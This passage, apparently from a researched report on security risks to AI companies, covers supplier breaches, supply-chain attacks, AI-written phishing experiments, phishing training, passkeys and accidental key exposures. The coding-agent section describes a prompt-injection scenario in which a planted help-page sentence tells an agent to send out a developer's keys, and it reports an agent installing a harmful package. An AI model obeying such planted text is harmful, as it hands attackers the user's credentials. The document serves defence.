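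Mercor's losses are less certain. The extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan could not establish how the gang had obtained the data. According to unconfirmed reports, the breach also exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. If these reports are true, the AI companies lost information about their training methods through a supplier, without anyone breaking into their own systems.

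Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, and two other customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April, as summarised in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The plaintiffs say the breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws by collecting and sharing such data.

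### Coding agents with a developer's permissions

Many developers now give part of their work to coding agents, AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands. An agent usually runs with the permissions of the developer who started it. If Mara, the engineer from the earlier example, can read a key or start a training job, her agent probably can too.

The agent can also be misled. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose Mara asks her agent to find out why a package won't install. The agent opens the package's help page, where an attacker has planted a sentence telling AI agents to send a settings file to a certain address. If the agent complies, the attacker gets Mara's keys, even though she never saw the page and made no mistake that phishing training would have corrected. Security researchers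 call this attack prompt injection.

Agents also install packages, often without anyone reviewing the choice closely. Researchers at ReversingLabs reported a case in which Claude added a harmful package to a cryptocurrency trading program. An agent running overnight may install a harmful release during the few hours it is available. Asking the developer to approve each command helps, but a developer who has approved forty harmless commands is unlikely to check the next one carefully.

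On the other hand, an AI assistant protected the developer in Mateo Sanguino's case. He asked it to read the project before anything ran. A company can enforce that order by letting the checking agent read files but not run commands or use the network.

### Limiting what harmful code can reach

Zanki advises developers to treat any outside project as malicious and to open it only in a sandbox or virtual machine, which is isolated from the rest of the computer. This protects against both malicious coding tests and misled agents, provided that nobody copies real keys into the sandbox. Larsen and colleagues also recommend moving keys from plain files to the operating system's protected store. This is weaker protection, because on the Mac that Inman and Hernandez describe, the attackers used malware that could also steal credentials from that store.

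LiteLLM is replacing its permanent publishing keys with ones that expire soon after use, which reduces what a thief can do with a stolen key later. Harmful code that runs during a release could still use a key before it expires, so Dholakia and Jaff are also separating the security scans from the step that publishes new versions.

Signed releases let users verify that a package came from the project's own release process. According to Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026), the axios project had a signed process, but the attackers bypassed it by publishing directly with the stolen credentials. The missing signature was a warning only to companies whose tools check for one and refuse to install without it.

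Delaying updates would have stopped both attacks at most companies. A company that blocks package versions less than a day old never installs a bad version that is removed within three hours. OpenAI had set no minimum package age for the process that ran the bad axios version, and it had not pinned the component involved to an exact version.

OpenAI was still introducing the delay in May 2026 when a tampered version of TanStack, another set of open-source packages, infected two employees' devices. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from code repositories that the two employees could open. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to ask its Mac users to update again. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), neither device had yet received the new settings, which would have prevented the download.

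A delay also holds back urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions. Even if every company waited, bad versions on npm and PyPI could still be found, partly because security companies scan new releases automatically. The Graphalgo attackers seem to have recognized this. In their later tests, they moved the harmful packages to GitHub, where Zanki says there is much less monitoring, and where a minimum age set for npm packages may not apply.

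## What AI has changed in phishing

The fake recruiters and executives in these cases had to research their targets, write to them convincingly and sometimes keep a conversation going for weeks. That used to take skilled people, which limited how many targets an attacker could pursue at once. Language models can now do much of the work for a few cents per target.

AI tools help most in the early stages of an attack. A model can search the web for a person's job, projects and colleagues and turn the results into a short profile. It can write fluently in a language the attacker doesn't speak, so clumsy grammar is no longer much of a warning sign. It can also answer the target's replies, and with speech software it can hold a phone conversation. Voice cloning and deepfake video can imitate a particular person, such as the target's manager.

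AI-written messages have less effect on what happens after the target clicks. The attacker still needs a working relay site or malware, and a passkey stops a relay site whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

### Experiments with AI-written emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment in 2024. It first appeared that year as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, and then in a journal as *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026). The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. For two of the four groups, an automated tool used GPT-4o to research each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email.

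Twelve percent of the people who received ordinary spam clicked the link. The rate was 54 percent for emails written by human experts, 54 percent for fully automated AI emails, and 56 percent for AI emails that people had checked and corrected.

The automated emails matched the experts' emails in this trial, but each group had only about 25 people, so a real difference of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts offered their whole group a place on a research project broad enough to suit many fields, while the AI tailored each email to the recipient's own work. About 28 percent of the participants came from technology or computer science, but Heiding and colleagues did not analyse them separately.

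A later trial had a lower success rate. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), AI-written emails compromised 11 percent of 108 elderly volunteers, who have little in common with an AI company's engineers.

In the largest test of personalised phishing emails, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) emailed 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. For the personalised emails, the researchers started with only email addresses. Small open models, running on a single graphics chip, filtered the results of a web search for each address, wrote a profile and then composed an email. Other employees received a generic email written by either a person or GPT-4o.

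The personalised AI emails had a click rate of 10.0 percent, compared with 3.7 percent for the generic AI email and 4.1 percent for the generic human one. A senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. These had the highest click rate, at 24.2 percent.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost tripled the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom the search had found nothing, and the personalised ones went only to employees with some public information. Their results for the separate groups allow a fairer comparison:

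| Public information about the employee | Personalised AI email | Generic AI email | Generic human email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None found | Not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Among employees with public information, the generic emails had an average click rate of about 6 percent, so personalisation multiplied the rate by roughly 1.7. This estimate is also uncertain because only 600 of these employees received a generic email.

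Employees with the most public information about them were the least likely to click on a personalised email. This matters for AI companies, whose researchers often have long public records. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift off the subject, which made the emails less specific. A stronger model might not have this weakness, since ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models in a small side trial.

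The university probably reduced clicks by warning employees a week in advance that a phishing exercise was coming, but increased them by setting its spam filter to let the emails through. Technical personnel were among the recipients, but Czybik and colleagues give no separate click rate for them. They also measured only clicks, as Heiding and colleagues did in 2024, and an employee who clicks may still not enter a password on the page that follows.

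All of these models are now old, so the experiments are better evidence of what attackers could do cheaply in 2024 and 2025 than of the limits of current models.

### Experiments with AI voices

Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, tested whether an AI caller could get people to give up secrets. Vishing is phishing by voice. They connected GPT-4 Turbo to speech software and a telephone service, then recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. Each participant took three calls without knowing that the caller was an AI. In one call, the AI tried to obtain the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's social security number, or the secretary's username and password. All of this information was fictitious.

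Overall, 52 percent of the participants gave up the secret. The rate was 77 percent among those told only to act professionally and 33 percent among those who had heard that the company had already suffered such attacks.

The results for passwords are the most relevant to a company's help desk. The caller posed as IT support and obtained the username and password from 35 of the 80 people it asked. Of the 20 people given the least warning, 14 gave them up, compared with 6 of the 20 given the most warning. Many who didn't comply put the caller off, for example by offering to pass the request to a colleague or asking for an email.

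These figures don't predict how often such a call would work on real staff, because the participants had nothing of their own to lose and were being paid to be helpful to callers. The experiment also had no human caller for comparison, so it shows that an AI can do this job but not that it does it better than a person. Figueiredo and colleagues put the cost of a successful call at $0.50 to $1.16, which is probably the more important result, since telephone fraud has always needed one person per call.

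Few people can tell from the voice alone whether a caller is human or AI. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants listened to 16 recordings in the style of scam calls, half by people and half by AI, and classified only 37.5 percent correctly, compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Most listeners took 75 percent of the AI clips for human and 62.5 percent of the human clips for AI, so the cues they relied on seem to have misled them. The study had a tiny sample and tested whether people could recognize AI voices, not whether they would have done what the caller asked.

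Neither experiment cloned a voice the listener knew. A colleague's voice could be more persuasive than a stranger's, but these results can't show by how much.

### What OpenAI and Google have seen attackers do

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups other security researchers already knew about. The users wrote in Chinese, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor sector, US universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and to help with malware.

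A typical email was short, formal and polite, and claimed to come from an academic, a company or a conference. The users asked for changes of tone, regional wording and references to particular institutions, but left in obvious mistakes such as implausible contact details. OpenAI concluded that the users had mainly gained "incremental efficiency". It had similarly concluded that its models gave SweetSpecter nothing new.

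The same users looked into automating more of the work with DeepSeek's models. They wanted to turn web pages into a list of email addresses, with content likely to interest each person. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead. Czybik and colleagues later built something similar.

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes similar uses of Google's Gemini models. An Iranian state group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to research technical jobs and salaries at security and defence companies. Another group searched for the email addresses of particular targets, and Google saw the group send phishing emails to all of them soon afterwards.

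Google also described attackers using models to hold long, believable conversations before sending anything harmful. An employee who exchanges several sensible messages with a stranger therefore learns little about whether the stranger is genuine.

In May, attackers were asking models to map the departments and suppliers of large companies, according to that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. They were particularly interested in finance, internal security and human resources. One attacker tried to find out the make and model of a target's computer and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google also found suspected voice cloning, but in a pro-Russian influence campaign that imitated journalists, not in phishing.

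Attackers without the skill to set this up can buy it. Google reported in November 2025 that the underground market for AI tools had matured and that several products sold there supported phishing.

Both companies have an interest in saying that their models add little to attackers' abilities. They also see only part of the activity, because an attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no record with either company. Google's February finding that state groups had achieved no "breakthrough capabilities" covers late 2025. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used autonomous frameworks, in which several AI agents divide up a task. This describes hacking in general, so it doesn't establish that phishing has changed as much.

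### Figures for "AI-driven" phishing

Security companies sometimes publish a figure for the share of phishing that is "AI-driven". Emails don't reliably show whether AI was used to write them, so companies have to infer it, and the figure can vary greatly with the method they choose.

One way to estimate how much phishing is written by AI is to run phishing emails through software that guesses whether a model wrote the text. Suppose a company has a hypothetical set of 10,000 phishing emails, of which AI wrote 500, or 5 percent. The software correctly flags 90 percent of those 500, which is 450 emails, but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 9,500, which is 950. The company would then report that 1,400 emails, or 14 percent, were written by AI, nearly three times the true share.

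The definition of AI-written phishing also matters, since a broad one might include an email that a person wrote and a model translated, or any attack in which a model helped build the website. The collection may be unrepresentative because it usually contains the emails that the company's own product caught. The company may also be selling a defence against AI-written phishing.

Even an accurate figure for the share of phishing that is "AI-driven" would be a poor measure of harm. In the German experiment, the generic AI email did no better overall than the generic human one. If all attackers switched from old templates to generic AI-written ones, the share could approach 100 percent without more people clicking.

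### How cheaper lures change the economics

An attacker's average return per target is the chance of success multiplied by the value of a success, minus the cost of the attempt. In a hypothetical case where an attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a success is worth $5,000, the attempt is worth $50 on average before costs. The attacker would lose an average of $50 if the lure cost $100 to prepare, but gain $49 if it cost $1.

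The chance of success is the same in both cases. AI can make an attack profitable by making the emails much cheaper to write, even if they are no better than a person's.

Lower costs also make it profitable to target people whose access is less valuable. At a 1 percent chance of success, a $100 lure is profitable only if a success is worth more than $10,000, but a $1 lure is profitable if a success is worth more than $100. An attacker who once had reason to research only senior engineers could now afford to research every intern and contractor whose name is online.

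For the most valuable targets, writing phishing emails by hand can still be the better choice. Czybik and colleagues spent about seven minutes on each handwritten email and less than $0.03 on each automated one. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, seven minutes of a skilled writer's time costs $3.50. With the experiment's click rates, the handwritten email is worth the extra expense if a click is worth more than about $24 to the attacker. A click from someone who can access a model's weights would be worth far more.

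An attacker who wants one particular model may target only a few dozen people, and could already have a person write to each of them. AI therefore probably increases the number of people at risk more than it increases the danger to those few. This could change if models start writing better emails than skilled people do.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI raises the profits of large phishing campaigns by up to 50 times. Much of that estimate depends on the rates at which visitors to ordinary commercial websites become customers, which they used because they had no good data on how often a phishing click leads to a payment. They also left out the time an attacker spends turning a click into money, and acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is.

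### AI on the defenders' side

Companies can use the same models to read incoming email. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails, and it marked 353 (97.25 percent) as suspicious. It caught all 51 AI-written emails from their experiment. The ten it missed were everyday phishing emails from online databases, which the researchers had expected to be easy to detect.

The choice of model made a large difference. GPT-4o caught only 15 percent of those 51 emails. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949.

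There is much less evidence on false alarms, and a company can't use such a filter if it raises too many. Claude flagged none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. A filter that flags 15 percent of legitimate emails would still flag none of 18 about one time in twenty. At a company that receives 100,000 legitimate emails a day, even a 1 percent error rate would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

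Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion. An attacker who has taken over a colleague's account would be writing from a real company address, so the result may not apply to phishing from inside the company.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening costs between $3 and $9 per thousand emails, which is less per email than an attacker pays to write a phishing email. But the company has to screen all its mail, while the attacker pays only for the phishing emails.

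Models can also help employees investigate messages they have received. Heiding and colleagues asked five models how to respond to suspicious emails. They gave sound advice, such as checking the request through a second channel. The developer in Mateo Sanguino's case used an AI assistant in much the same way. An employee has to stop and ask for this help, which is harder during a phone call, when the caller is waiting for an answer.

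## Which defences against phishing work

An attacker who writes to a whole company needs only one employee to fall for the message. Suppose that each of n people falls for it with probability p, independently of the others. Everyone resists with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one victim is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 employees each receive one phishing message and each independently has a 2 percent chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is about 98 percent. If better vigilance halves each person's chance to 1 percent, the chance that someone falls for it is still about 87 percent. To bring that down to 10 percent, each person's chance would have to fall to about 0.05 percent, or one mistake in every 1,900 messages.

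Real employees warn each other, so their decisions aren't independent, and one early report can protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the message. Vigilance also helps in a way the formula doesn't measure, because halving p halves the average number of victims, from four to two, which leaves fewer accounts to clean up. But if one account can lead to training code or model weights, a company can't depend on every employee spotting every fake.

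### Experiments on training

Companies usually train staff with a yearly course and simulated phishing emails. An employee who falls for a simulated email sees a page that explains the mistake, a method researchers call embedded training. Measuring its effect requires a control group that gets the same emails but no training.

Three large experiments randomly assigned employees to such groups. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied employees at a large company active in logistics, finance and transport. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied employees at UC San Diego Health, a medical centre. The most recent, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), studied employees at a US financial technology firm.

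| Experiment | Employees and length | Training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lain and colleagues | 14,733 people, 15 months, eight emails each | Voluntary web page after a failure | 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, in the trained half and 2,155 in the untrained half |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 people, eight monthly rounds in 2023 | Four kinds of web page after a click | Click rate 1.7 percentage points lower with training |
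| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 people, about five months, one email each | Compulsory lectures, with or without exercises | 10.5 percent of trained staff clicked and 9.8 percent of untrained staff, not a significant difference |

In the first experiment, training seems to have made people more vulnerable, possibly because it reassured them. In a later questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the training page said that seeing it made them feel safe. Some may have thought that the company had just blocked a real attack. However, only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and the experiment tested only voluntary training.

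Ho and colleagues found that training had a small benefit. Averaged over their ten emails, nearly 14 percent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 percent of the trained groups. The choice of email mattered far more than training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8 percent. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once.

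More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 percent lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received one but didn't finish. This could be because careful people are more likely to finish exercises, although people who finished a page of plain text showed no such improvement. Employees who had taken the yearly course within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue for it.

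Rozema and Davis had a control group of only 462 people, because the firm had to train most of its staff for legal reasons. With so few untrained people, the true effect of training could plausibly be anything from a benefit of about two percentage points to a harm of more than three, so the experiment can't rule out the small benefit that Ho and colleagues found.

It also hints that training helps against the most convincing emails, where the benefit appeared about nine percentage points larger than on the easiest ones. Rozema and Davis treat the overall pattern as not significant, although their p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Probably fewer than 200 untrained people received a hard email, so this needs a larger test.

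### Reminders and repeat clickers

If few people read the training page, any benefit may come from the reminder that phishing exists. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested this on 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who entered their details on a fake site saw a training page. Others received only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. Those in the control group never learned that they had failed a test.

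In the control group, about ten of the 127 people who failed at least one test failed all three. The training page reduced this to about one of 151, and the warning email to about two of 136. The warning email also reduced repeated clicks more than the training page did, though it taught nothing about phishing. These numbers are small, but they fit the interviews, in which even employees who had failed repeatedly did not find the training material useful. Requiring the most vulnerable people to complete the training material did not significantly improve results, and neither did promising a box of chocolates for reporting an email.

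Some people click on phishing emails more than others. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* that, among 19,341 university employees, 20 percent of those who clicked on one simulated phishing email also clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who hadn't. They conclude that this gap mostly reflects lasting differences between people. However, their estimates of how much the earlier click itself raises the risk range from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and the highest would explain about two thirds of the gap.

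The design of the training page also seemed to matter. Pages that urged employees to report suspicious emails, or explained how phishing exploits emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed the extra risk after a click. But everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't show what would have happened without one.

### The case for training

Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, a company that sells phishing training, calls the negative studies "limited, sub-optimal". In *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?*, a reply to the San Diego results published by SC Media, he says that customers who follow the company's advice, including at least one simulated email a month, see click rates fall from over 30 percent to under 5 percent. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* (2023) cites data on more than 32 million users.

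A larger sample doesn't solve the main problem, the lack of an untrained comparison group. At UC San Diego Health, switching from the vacation email to the password email would have cut the click rate from 30.8 to 1.8 percent without anyone learning anything. The objection about frequency is also weak here, since the medical centre sent its emails roughly monthly. Its yearly course, which showed no effect, used KnowBe4's own material. Grimes acknowledges being biased.

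The better independent evidence for training comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), a year-long study of more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies. Employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5 percent in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter.

This study had no untrained group either, and its emails varied at least as much as those in San Diego, with failure rates from zero to 36 percent. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70 percent of the people who failed once never failed again. Training may not explain this, because more than two thirds of those who failed once in the untrained Swiss control group didn't fail again either. However, the Swiss employees received only three emails, so they had fewer chances to repeat the mistake.

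Training clearly teaches people something. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of security training and found that it improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. An employee may recognise a phishing email in a quiz and still click on one at work.

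A company may still want to train its staff, because laws and customers often require it and new employees need to know where to report an attack. But the controlled experiments give no reason to expect training to reduce p to anywhere near one in 1,900.

### Warnings on suspicious emails

Lain and colleagues also tested a warning above the simulated emails in their first experiment. Employees who saw no warning clicked on about 10 percent of the emails, while those who saw a short notice that the email looked suspicious clicked on 3.6 percent. This was a much larger improvement than in any of the training experiments. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion was not significantly better.

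In daily use, a warning can help only if the mail filter has already flagged the email as suspicious. The experiment put warnings on every simulated phishing email in the two warning groups but not on legitimate emails that looked odd, so employees could have learned that a warning always meant phishing. They might pay less attention if warnings also appeared on ordinary invoices. Even at a click rate of 3.6 percent, at least one of 200 recipients would almost certainly click.

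### How a passkey stops a relay site

Passwords and login codes are text that anyone can type into the right page, so a relay site can capture them and use them to log in to the real site. Passkeys and hardware security keys replace the text with a cryptographic signature that is valid only for one site and one login. A hardware security key is a small device that connects to a computer or phone. A passkey works the same way but is usually stored on the phone or laptop itself.

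When Mara, the engineer from the earlier examples, registers a key with her company's login service, the key creates a pair of linked numbers. One, the private key, stays on her device or, with some passkeys, in an encrypted store that her devices share. The other, the public key, goes to the login service. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but can't make one. Her device also records which site the pair belongs to.

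Each login then takes four steps:

1. The login service sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
2. Mara's browser passes the challenge to her key together with the address of the site she is visiting. The browser works out this address itself, so the page can't supply a false one.
3. The key looks for a pair that belongs to that address. If it has one, Mara confirms with a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and the key signs a message that covers both the challenge and the address.
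4. The service uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose Mara follows a link to a relay site instead. The attacker's server can fetch a genuine challenge from the company and pass it to her. But her browser gives the key the relay site's address. The key has no key pair for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if a software fault allowed a signature, it would cover the wrong address and the company's service would reject it. The attacker couldn't correct the address, because any change would make the signature invalid.

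The defence works even if Mara never notices that the address is wrong. For this kind of attack, p no longer depends on how tired or busy people are, so the size of the staff matters much less.

Password managers protect against phishing in a similar way to hardware keys, by filling in a password only on the site it belongs to. The protection is weaker because an employee who thinks the password manager has malfunctioned can still copy the password into a fake page by hand, which is impossible with a hardware key's private key. Ho and colleagues suggest both as a better use of money than training.

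### The attack on Cloudflare

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2022) described a relay attack on its staff. On July 20, 2022, at least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, on both work and personal phones. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at an address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare monitors new addresses that use its name, but this one was too new to have been listed.

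Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake login page, which immediately forwarded them to the attacker and could also ask for a login code. The attacker tried the passwords on the real login page but couldn't log in without a hardware key. Cloudflare found no sign that the attacker had got into any of its systems.

Three of the 76 known recipients, about 4 percent, fell victim at a company that trains every employee to report anything suspicious. At that rate, the formula gives a 95 percent chance of at least one victim among 76 recipients.

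Around the same time, a very similar attack succeeded against Twilio, a communications company. HotHardware's *Cloudflare Details How It Thwarted The Same Smishing Attack That Stung Twilio* presumes, without confirming, that Twilio relied on one-time codes. If it did, the two cases come close to a natural experiment.

Cloudflare had accepted only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, and said in 2022 that it had not seen a successful phishing attack since introducing hardware keys. The company sells security services and used the incident to advertise them. Still, its logs recorded login attempts that used correct passwords but failed the key check, which is direct evidence that the keys blocked the attack.

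### What can still go wrong

A passkey protects an account only if the company turns off the weaker ways to log in. If the service still offers a texted code to anyone who can't use their passkey, an attacker can use a relay site to get that code instead. Cloudflare avoided this by requiring hardware keys for all its applications. Older software may not support hardware keys, and any system a company exempts for that reason remains open to relay attacks.

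Account recovery is harder to secure, because people lose phones and security keys and need a way back in. Attackers have phoned help desks and persuaded them to register new devices. A company can give each employee a second key to keep at home, so that most employees who lose one don't need the help desk. It can require the others to appear in person.

Attackers can still use malware to copy a session token from Mara's laptop after she has passed the passkey check. Shorter sessions limit how long a stolen token works. Some services can also tie a token to one device, or repeat the passkey check before a sensitive action such as adding a new login method.

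Malware that controls Mara's laptop can act from it after she logs in, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a token. SweetSpecter's attachment and the fake coding tests did not use a false login page. The false login page that targeted Cloudflare would also have offered remote-control software to anyone who got past the login steps. No employee got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

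Passkeys also don't prevent device-code phishing, because the victim logs in on the genuine site. They don't protect an API key stored in a file either, because a program can use the key without going through the employee's login.

### Employees as an alarm system

A phishing message sent to 200 people is likely to reach someone who falls for it, but also someone who recognises it. If that person reports it quickly, the company can delete the message from other mailboxes, block the fake site and look for anyone who has already logged in there.

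Lain and colleagues measured how quickly employees report phishing emails. In their first experiment, the company they studied added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 percent of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20 percent within 15 minutes, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. They estimate that a campaign reaching 100 employees would produce 8 to 25 reports, with a high probability of at least one in the first five minutes.

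That estimate is somewhat optimistic at the lower end. If each report has a 10 percent chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance that at least one does is 93 percent with 25 reports but only 57 percent with 8. Even with 8 reports, the chance that at least one arrives within half an hour is about 94 percent. The calculation treats reports as independent. The experiment also sent its emails at random times, so it did not directly measure the response to a mass mailing.

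Employees didn't tire of reporting over the 15 months, and those who were told they had correctly reported phishing were more likely to report again. The extra work was manageable. Employees sent in 7,191 emails that were not part of the experiment, and software sorted most of them, leaving about one and a half emails a day for the security staff. In the last five months, the reports exposed 252 real phishing campaigns.

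Staff don't always report a phishing email before someone clicks on it. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated phishing emails that were both reported and clicked. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. Trained staff were not significantly more likely to report than untrained staff.

Spear phishing targets fewer employees, so fewer can report it. Employees who used computers for varied office work, the group most like an AI company's staff, reported 22 percent of the simulated phishing emails they received. At that rate, an attack on five people has a 71 percent chance of producing at least one report, however late. SweetSpecter emailed only a handful of OpenAI employees, and OpenAI learned of the attempt from an outside source.

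Quick reports from employees made Cloudflare's fast response possible. The first employees reported the text messages within about a minute. Two minutes after that, the security team had confirmed that company devices could no longer reach the fake site, and six minutes later it had warned all staff. The hosting provider took the site down within 40 minutes of the first message. More than 90 percent of the reports the team receives turn out to be harmless, but Cloudflare never discourages employees from reporting.

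The most useful report often comes from someone who has just fallen for a phishing email, because that person knows which account is at risk. In the first experiment by Lain and colleagues, about 6 percent of the untrained employees who fell for a simulated email reported it immediately afterwards. An employee who expects a reprimand for reporting has a reason to keep quiet, because the attack may never be traced back to them. While they stay quiet, the attacker can keep using the account.

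This argument is based on incentives, and none of these experiments measured how much punishment reduces reporting. The 2024 experiment found that a mild threat reduced repeated failures, but it did not test whether employees became less honest about mistakes. The threatened penalty was only a training course, while some companies cut off internet access or put people's jobs at risk. Even a threat that prevents some clicks could leave a company worse off if it delays the report of a real attack by a day. Cloudflare did not reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords.

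## Careless exposure of keys, code and data

Companies also expose keys, code and data without being attacked. An employee publishes or shares something for a good reason and accidentally includes sensitive material. The company may not notice, because its systems keep working normally. In most of the documented cases at AI companies, an outside researcher or journalist reported the exposure.

### Keys in public code

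In early 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published code containing a working API key, the same mistake Mara made in the earlier example.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, constantly scans public code on GitHub. On March 2, 2025, its system found the key in a settings file and automatically emailed the person who had uploaded it. The email address was at x.ai, but GitGuardian was sending hundreds of such alerts and none of its staff looked further. The key kept working after the alert.

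Almost two months later, Philippe Caturegli, an independent security researcher, publicised the key on LinkedIn. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, GitGuardian then found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. Some of these models were unreleased, and some seemed to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

GitGuardian spent several hours looking for a security contact at xAI and sent a warning on April 30. Twelve hours later, xAI asked GitGuardian to resubmit it through a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. A few hours after that, the code disappeared from GitHub and the key stopped working. The key had been public for about 60 days. The researchers established which models it could reach. It allowed its holder to send requests to those models but not to obtain their weights. There is no public evidence that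 anyone misused it.

In July, an employee of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting department, published a script containing another xAI key. The key could reach at least 52 models, one of them only days old. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the employee removed the code soon after Caturegli sent a warning, but the key still worked the next day. Deleting the code doesn't cancel the key, so anyone who has copied it can keep using it. The July report describes the first leaker as a DOGE employee too, but that conflicts with the site's May report and the x.ai address, so the first leaker probably worked at xAI.

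A contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also kept credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts in a public repository until May 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

### A storage link that opened too much

In 2020, Microsoft AI researchers published image recognition models. The files were too large to host easily on GitHub, so the project's page linked to Microsoft's cloud storage. The link contained a token, a signed piece of text that gave access to anyone who used it. Whoever creates such a token chooses which files it opens, what a visitor may do with them and when it expires.

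This token opened the whole storage account instead of just the models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* gives the timeline:

1. On July 20, 2020, the link first appeared on GitHub, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021.
2. On October 6, 2021, the day after it expired, someone extended it to 2051.
3. On June 22, 2023, researchers at Wiz found it during a search for exposed storage and told Microsoft.
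4. On June 24, 2023, Microsoft cancelled it.

The exposure had lasted almost three years. Wiz found backups of two employees' computers among the 38 terabytes of private data. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) confirmed that the link had exposed the backups and messages but said that it had exposed no customer data and put no other internal service at risk.

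The link also let visitors change or delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an intruder could have planted malware in files that other researchers trusted. Nobody has reported that this happened. It is also unknown whether anyone besides Wiz opened the private files, and Microsoft may not have the records to find out, because a company has to turn on logging separately for each storage account. Trend Micro, another security company, also investigated overly permissive storage links at Microsoft.

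### Anthropic's two accidental publications

On March 26, 2026, Anthropic learned from a journalist that nearly 3,000 unpublished files in the system it used to manage its website were open to the public. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that anything staff uploaded to the system was public unless they marked it private. The website had no visible links to the files, but anyone who knew how to request them from the system could get them.

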